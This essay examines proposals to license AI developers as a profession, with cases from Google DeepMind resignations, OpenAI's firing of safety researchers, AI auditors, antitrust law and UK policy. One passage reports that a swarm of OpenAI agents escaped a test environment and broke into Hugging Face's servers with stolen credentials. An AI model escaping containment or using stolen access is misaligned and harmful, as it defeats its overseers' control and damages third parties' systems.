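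This time the staff failed to stop the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes the attempt that Alex Turner (not Jacob Turner, who wrote *Robot Rules*) made from inside the company. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of reprisals. Andreas Kirsch, who left the same month, said Google appeared to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

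A professional body could have written a rule that Google had no power to delete. It might have forbidden members to deliver a target-selection system unless they had tested its human controls. The rule would still have applied to engineers who moved to any of the other seven companies, as a guild's boycott followed its members. It would have applied only within the body's jurisdiction, so a British regulator could have covered Liguori but not her colleagues in California.

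A profession for AI developers probably could not have kept Google out of military work altogether. Doctors and engineers serve in armies without breaking their professional rules, and AI developers disagree about whether to do military work. A government that wanted the technology would also be reluctant to give a regulator the power to forbid such work. Even a narrower rule would be hard to apply to classified projects, because an engineer can't vouch for a use that she isn't allowed to see.

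A law creating the profession might have made speaking out a little easier. Liguori said that she was barred for life from criticising Google, and she broke her silence anyway. The law could let members report to the regulator despite such a clause, though that would not have given her the right to speak to the BBC.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raises the same question about confidentiality. In July the company had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

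Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni made their dismissals public on 8 October, in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company replied the next day, saying it had parted ways with them the previous week. OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

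*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests, and they fear other staff will now be less willing to disagree openly.

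These accounts do not settle who was right. Before the dispute, a professional body could have set rules on what a developer may tell an outside investigator and given confidential advice in doubtful cases. Afterwards, it could have examined the material in private and published a finding, so that OpenAI's investigation was not the only one.

The finding might have gone against the researchers, because lawyers and doctors have strict duties of confidentiality and an AI profession would need them too. A regulator also could not easily have saved their jobs. NiFhaolain and colleagues want a law that bars employers from dismissing professionals for carrying out their duties, but someone who wins a dismissal claim usually receives compensation rather than their job back.

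### Who counts as an AI professional

The three researchers might not have belonged to the profession, since it is debatable whether studying how to monitor AI counts as developing it. Turner and Goodman define an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business". They took the approach from British financial services, where people with varied backgrounds and job titles do work that keeps changing. The rules there apply according to what a person does, which is called regulation by function. This suits AI, where one developer may have a doctorate in physics and another no degree, and it stops a company from avoiding the rules by changing its engineers' job titles.

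Turner and Goodman count a salaried engineer as an AI professional even if she works at a non-profit, because developing AI in the course of business means being paid for it. They don't discuss the other cases below, so those answers are inferences from their definition.

An unpaid contributor to an open-source project, whose code anyone may copy, falls outside the profession. If a hospital builds her code into a diagnostic tool, the hospital's own engineers are AI professionals and would have to check it. They could check a few hundred lines of code, but a large trained model is much harder to check. Pay is also a poor guide to danger, since the contributor would enter the profession once a company paid her for the same work.

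A manager who decides what a model should be rewarded for during training should count as an AI developer even if she writes no code, because she makes the kind of choices that Turner and Goodman say shape how a system operates. It is less clear who else should count. Workers paid to rate a chatbot's answers also shape its training, but little would be gained by making them sit professional exams. An executive who brings forward a release date arguably develops nothing, but may affect safety more than the manager or the raters.

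Coding tools make it even harder to say who "develops" AI. The Gradient Institute reports that in mid-2024 the best AI models could solve about a third of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are drawn from real software projects, and that two years later they could solve roughly 95%. It cautions that writing code is not the same as engineering software. An engineer whose code comes mostly from an AI still chooses what to build, how to test it and when to release it, so she remains an AI professional. But she can't read everything a team of AI agents produces, so her duties would have to concern testing and release more than the code itself.

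The same tools could bring people whom nobody would call engineers into the profession. An office manager who asks an AI model to build a tool for ranking job applicants is developing an AI system as part of her paid work, so the definition, read literally, would include her.

The size of the register depends greatly on the definition chosen. In his notes, Turner cites a 2017 estimate by the Chinese company Tencent of 300,000 AI engineers worldwide. He also cites an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that 2.9 million people in the United States alone have data science and analytics skills, though he adds that not all of them would be AI professionals.

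### The AI Architect

NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a much smaller profession. Most people who work on AI would stay unregulated, but the law would require an "AI Architect" to sign off certain systems. She would check the data, approve the system at set stages of development and deployment, and oversee any substantial change afterwards. She would also vouch for the company's explanations to people affected by the system's decisions. At a bank, for instance, she would answer for whether the reasons given to a rejected loan applicant were the real ones.

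The AI Architect would carry insurance. If a system caused harm, the people affected could sue her for negligence, and her regulator would decide separately whether to discipline her or strike her off. The company would also remain liable. Governments could start by requiring an AI Architect for the systems they buy, which would create demand for the qualification before it became compulsory elsewhere.

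This design makes the hard cases easier because it doesn't matter who wrote the code, whether they were paid or whether they were human, as long as a qualified person has approved the result. It also avoids a problem Canada has had. Every province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work in its own way, and the national engineering body has found the practice hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Approving a system is a more distinct act than developing one, so a regulator could more easily tell who had approved one without permission.

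The drawback is that the scheme depends so heavily on one person. She would rely on what hundreds of colleagues told her, and a company might treat her as someone to blame. Her approval would also mean less for a general-purpose model, whose later uses she can't foresee. Her colleagues would gain no professional duty or protection of their own. The scheme would have helped Liguori or the three OpenAI researchers only if they had been the Architects for the systems concerned.

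When Turner and Goodman wrote, British financial regulation already dealt with this problem by dividing staff into tiers. The most senior managers needed the regulator's approval and were accountable for defined areas of the business. Firms had to certify each year that staff in other jobs that could cause significant harm were fit to do them, and basic rules of conduct applied to almost everyone else. An AI profession with similar tiers could require a named person to approve each high-risk system and also give the engineers under her a duty to speak up. Turner and Goodman borrowed the idea of regulating by function but not the tiers, so under their single definition, the office manager would have the same duties as the head of a frontier laboratory.

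## Licences, auditors and sanctions: how the duties would be enforced

Turner and Goodman want AI professionals who neglect their duties to face sanctions, but they leave most of the enforcement system for others to design. Suppose the engineer at the bank skips a test that would have shown that her loan approval model wrongly refuses many disabled applicants. To penalise her, the system would need a rule requiring the test, a way to discover that she skipped it, and somebody with the authority to decide that she broke the rule.

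### From breach to penalty

In their Law Society Gazette article, Turner and Goodman do not name a body for any of these tasks. The closest they come to a model is the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and they note that very few lawyers would question its existence. The Authority writes the rules for solicitors in England and Wales and investigates complaints. It can impose fines itself, but only a separate tribunal can strike a solicitor off. If AI had a similar system, a regulator would write the testing rule and investigate the engineer, and an independent panel would decide whether she could keep working.

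Turner and Goodman point out that financial regulators can fine individuals and firms or ban them from the industry, and that people can also sue those who harmed them. They want similarly overlapping rules for AI developers, their companies and the technology itself. In the bank's case, a professional regulator could strike off the engineer and a financial regulator could fine the bank. A rule for the technology could keep the model out of use until it passed the missing test, and the rejected applicants could claim compensation.

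Each layer covers gaps in the others. If the engineer had moved abroad, the bank would still have to answer for the model. If the bank treated its fine as a business expense, she would still have a reason to refuse to skip the test next time. But Turner and Goodman don't explain how the layers would work together, including whether the professional regulator should wait for a court's findings. Nor do they mention retraining, which would suit a first mistake better than the loss of a career.

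Turner's *Robot Rules* has a part on monitoring, inspections and sanctions. The book's contents list two case studies there, one on how the EU sanctions its member states and the other on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, so neither focuses on individual engineers. Under the OECD guidelines, national offices hear complaints and offer mediation but cannot impose fines.

### AI auditors

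Discovering the breach may be the hardest step. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether anyone tested the model, and colleagues who know of the breach may be afraid to report it. In the book, Turner proposes independent specialists called AI auditors. Dent-Spargo describes a related idea from the chapter on rules for AI systems, in which a specialist panel or an audit program would check a system for bias during its design. At the bank, an auditor who asked for the test results before launch would have noticed that one set was missing.

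A trade of this kind, called AI assurance, now tests, audits and certifies AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, studied it together in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people who worked in assurance or knew it well. The study cites an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK offer AI assurance, including about 80 that specialise in it.

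The interviewees agreed on the purpose of the work but not on what it consists of. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for checks against a fixed standard, while others used it loosely because clients understood it. The interviewees thought a good team needed technical, legal and risk management skills, and that one person would rarely have all three in depth. The disagreement over what the work consists of is a problem for enforcement, because a regulator can't discipline an auditor for carelessness until the trade has agreed how the work should be done.

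They also disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisations. One proposed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testing and certification firms. Two wanted regulators to act against certified people who broke professional norms. Auditors would therefore help with enforcement, but they would also need rules, investigators and penalties of their own.

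Auditors need independence as much as skill. Groves and colleagues distinguish auditors hired by the company from reviewers who have no contract with it and whom a government might appoint. A bank that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Groves and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted cars with software that made their emissions look lower during official tests. An auditor of the loan model would need access to the version used on customers, and the right to audit it again after the bank changed it.

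### A professional body without borders

Turner also proposes a global professional body, and his notes on medicine show why it would be difficult to create. In the United States each state licenses its own doctors, so a doctor who moves from New York to New Jersey needs another licence. Turner adds that doctors from abroad struggle to practise there even when they come from countries with high-quality health systems. He also cites the EU's 2005 directive on professional qualifications, under which member states agreed on minimum training for doctors, including at least 5,500 hours of study, and must recognise one another's qualifications.

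The European system for recognising professional qualifications works for doctors because the countries first agreed on minimum training. For most professions without an agreed minimum, the host country can compare the applicant's training with its own and may require a test or a period of supervision. AI developers have no common curriculum, so they would start with this slower process. Britain left the system when it left the EU, so it would have to negotiate recognition of its AI qualifications.

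Mutual recognition also does little to stop a person from working remotely. A surgeon has to be near the patient, but an engineer struck off by a British tribunal could work from London for a company in Singapore, which could sell the product to British customers. Regulators could warn each other about people they had removed, as European medical regulators do. Britain could also require a registered professional to approve any high-risk system sold there, wherever its developers lived. That would give a national regulator some influence over foreign work without a global body.

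In 2023 Turner and Goodman urged the UK to act first and did not repeat the call for a global body. This is more practical, since only national law can stop someone from practising, but it postpones the border problem.

### Sharma's version

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, filled in many of the missing steps in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a March 2025 law review article. One of her examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the course of the disease. A review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals had already begun using such tools. Reviewers traced the failures to basic errors in training and testing. Sharma would treat such errors as malpractice, for which engineers could lose their licences.

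| Question | Turner, alone and with Goodman | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anyone paid to develop AI systems | Engineers who build commercial AI products; academic research and open-source work are exempt |
| Who sets the standards? | Not settled, though the book proposes a global professional body | A federal licensing board and professional associations |
| Who detects a breach? | Not settled, though the book proposes AI auditors | Colleagues and members of the public, who complain to the board |
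| Who judges it? | Not specified | A disciplinary tribunal, with a right of appeal |
| What can follow? | Fines, bans and striking off | Retraining, fines, supervision, limits on the licence, suspension or its loss |
| Can injured people sue? | Yes | Yes, for malpractice |

Sharma also proposes a way to assign blame in large teams. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but the conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply this rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. Her approach resembles the "AI Architect" of NiFhaolain and colleagues, but she would license the other engineers too.

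Sharma's plan for standards is less convincing. She wants them to be as thorough as the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to write. AI can change a great deal in six years. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist in December 2020. Sharma expects engineers to update their rules faster than legislators could, and says that even incomplete standards can prohibit the worst practices. Bryan Choi, another American law professor, doubts that AI engineers agree on enough for courts to hold them to a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that creating the profession would force them to agree. That is plausible for routine matters, such as testing a model on data it has not seen before, but much less plausible for the risks of the most advanced models, which researchers still dispute.

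The exemption for open-source work is a larger gap. Sharma compares open-source developers to doctors who research treatments in a laboratory and are not practising medicine. But anyone can download an open model, whereas patients cannot normally take an experimental drug home. She suggests that the profession might one day forbid its members to release highly capable models openly, but such a rule would not bind the people she exempts. Turner and Goodman's definition is broader here because it covers salaried engineers even if their company gives the model away.

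Sharma wants the profession to police itself, but she concedes that American medical boards lack the staff and money to do this well. She notes that the public often sees professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She proposes funding the AI board properly, publishing more about its cases and appointing lay members. She also suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These safeguards are sensible, but a profession with an outside enforcer would no longer be policing itself in the usual sense.

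According to Fordham, David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024. Sharma thanks him in the article for his advice, so he was not an independent observer.

### A driver's licence for the public

Professional exams would be excessive for the office manager with her tool for ranking job applicants. Turner's other licence, for members of the public, would suit her better. Amateurs already had professional tools in 2018, such as TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI models, which Turner cites in his notes. The office manager no longer even needs to know how to use TensorFlow.

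A driving test covers both the rules of the road and control of the car. An equivalent for AI might check that a user knows when a person must review the tool's decisions, how to test it for bias, and how to turn it off. The test would have to be short, because millions of people use AI at work.

Turner's notes also refer to British guidance on wine duty. At the time, people could make wine at home for their own use without a licence, but needed one to sell it. An AI licence could draw a similar line. A hobbyist could experiment at home without a licence, while the office manager would need one before using her tool on real applicants. This would be fairer than licensing every user, since many only want help with a letter.

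Enforcing even this rule would be difficult. Police can check drivers because cars have number plates and use public roads, but a regulator cannot see a person running a downloaded model on her own computer. Turner also cites the Dunblane massacre of 1996, after which Britain banned almost all private handguns. Nobody can collect every copy of a file the way police could collect the guns. Companies that offer AI online could ask for a licence number, but that would encourage the people most determined to avoid the rules to use downloaded models instead.

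The licence could still work where an organisation uses AI on other people. An inspector could check who built an employer's hiring tool and whether that person was licensed. Elsewhere, the lack of a licence would usually be discovered only after something had gone wrong, when it might increase the penalty. A public licence would therefore prevent careless use at work more effectively than deliberate misuse at home.

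### Growth, shortages and capture

Turner and Goodman directly address the objection that regulating developers would hamper growth. They reply that professionals would gain status, customers would trust AI products more, and the UK could compete on quality. As support, they cite the success of British professional services, which they say make up 80% of the country's GDP. That figure covers services of every kind, including shops, schools and hospitals. They also do not estimate what their scheme would cost.

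Groves and colleagues have better evidence for their point about trust. They cite UK government research which found that a lack of standards and regulation confused businesses and made them reluctant to adopt AI. Clear standards might therefore help growth. But the government could publish standards without licensing anybody, so this finding supports only part of the scheme.

Licensing could also worsen the shortage of AI engineers. Turner's notes cite a 2017 news report that the world needed millions of them, many times more than it had. A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024) argued that professions use licences to create shortages and raise their pay. The commenter mentioned South Korea, where thousands of trainee doctors walked out after the government tried in 2024 to add 2,000 medical school places a year.

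Sharma accepts that licences can be excessive, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that bad licences are not a reason to reject licensing altogether. She says even its harshest critics concede that some licences justify their costs, especially where customers cannot judge the quality of the work. She also suggests that AI engineering might eventually have different levels of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did. Different levels could ease a shortage if the basic licence were quick to obtain. They would also correct the main fault in Turner and Goodman's definition, which puts every paid developer in one group.

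Another of Schneier's readers preferred voluntary certificates from private bodies. These would cost less and would let employers decide which ones to trust. They work best when the person at risk chooses the engineer. An applicant for a loan doesn't choose the bank's engineer, so a certificate that the bank is free to ignore would not protect him.

Established companies might also capture the regulator. Sharma would limit this by having equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers on the board. She adds that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies, because an engineer who leaves to found a start-up takes her licence with her. However, a large company can more easily pay for an engineer's training and insurance than a start-up can. Few people outside the leading developers have worked on the most advanced models, so the board would depend on those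 companies' current or former staff to write standards for them.

### American competition law

A professional body in the United States might break antitrust law by forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. If competing companies agree not to make a product, American courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, argues that courts might judge a profession's ethical rule by a gentler test, the rule of reason, which weighs the good and bad effects on competition. To qualify, the rule would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as customers knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

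Public safety alone does not justify a professional body's restriction on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the competition statute. O'Keefe concludes that a rule against unsafe AI would have to benefit the customers. A professional body could argue this for a faulty diagnostic tool, since the hospital that buys it cannot easily judge its quality. The argument is weaker for a model that works well for its buyers but endangers everyone else.

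O'Keefe cautions that an AI safety rule might fail even under the rule of reason, the more lenient test. In O'Keefe's closest precedent, an appeals court in 1983 applied that test to the American Medical Association's (AMA) rule against associating with chiropractors, and the AMA later lost the case.

Congress could remove most of this difficulty by writing the duty into a statute, which is one advantage of Sharma's federal board over a private society. Sharma also sees competition law as a protection, because the Federal Trade Commission can use it against licensing boards that keep rivals out without good reason.

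### When the government is the problem

A government that creates a profession can misuse it, as happened with medicine in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. It could strike off engineers who refused to build surveillance systems, or make loyalty a condition of registration. Sharma still sees a profession as a check on the state. She points out that the American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture, and that the medical profession has renounced taking part in executions. She thinks AI engineers might similarly refuse to build facial recognition for the police until officers had proper training.

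A government can override a profession's rules. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that it could not, because a statute required a doctor to be present. An AI regulator would have more protection if ministers could not dismiss its members at will and engineers could appeal to the courts, but neither safeguard would stop a legislature from changing the law. A global body would be harder for one government to control, but it would depend on national governments to enforce its decisions.

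### What exists in 2026

The strongest British campaign for a licence comes from BCS, the chartered professional body for computing. Before the general election of July 2024, it called for a public register of people in AI and other high-stakes computing jobs. Graham Turner reports in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?* that BCS wanted the next government to make its Chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI. Members would have to renew their registration regularly. BCS can already expel a member, but its president, Alastair Revell, said "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them".

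BCS used the Post Office scandal to make its case. Faulty accounting software called Horizon had led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local post offices. BCS promised that, once the public inquiry ended, it would revoke the Chartered status of any member it found in breach of its code. Horizon was conventional software, so its developers would not have been AI professionals under Jacob Turner's definition, and BCS's broader register would suit a case like this better.

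Turner and Goodman wrote in December 2023 that no country had proposed professionalising AI. Sharma still presented her proposal as new in 2025, and no country appears to have created a licence specifically for AI developers since. Nigeria comes closest in form. A 1993 law set up a council to register computing professionals, but it covers computing in general. The legal duties in the EU and China fall on companies.

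British policy has also concentrated on companies. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few developers of the most powerful models, but by July 2025 Groves and colleagues described the proposed AI bill as "on uncertain footing". By then, the government was urging regulators to support growth. The promised bill would not have created a profession for engineers anyway.

The government has been more interested in a profession for the people who check AI. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for independent AI assurance. The department planned to convene experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The skills framework would address the disagreement that Groves and colleagues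 found among practitioners. But because the code is voluntary, an auditor who broke it could lose clients but keep auditing.
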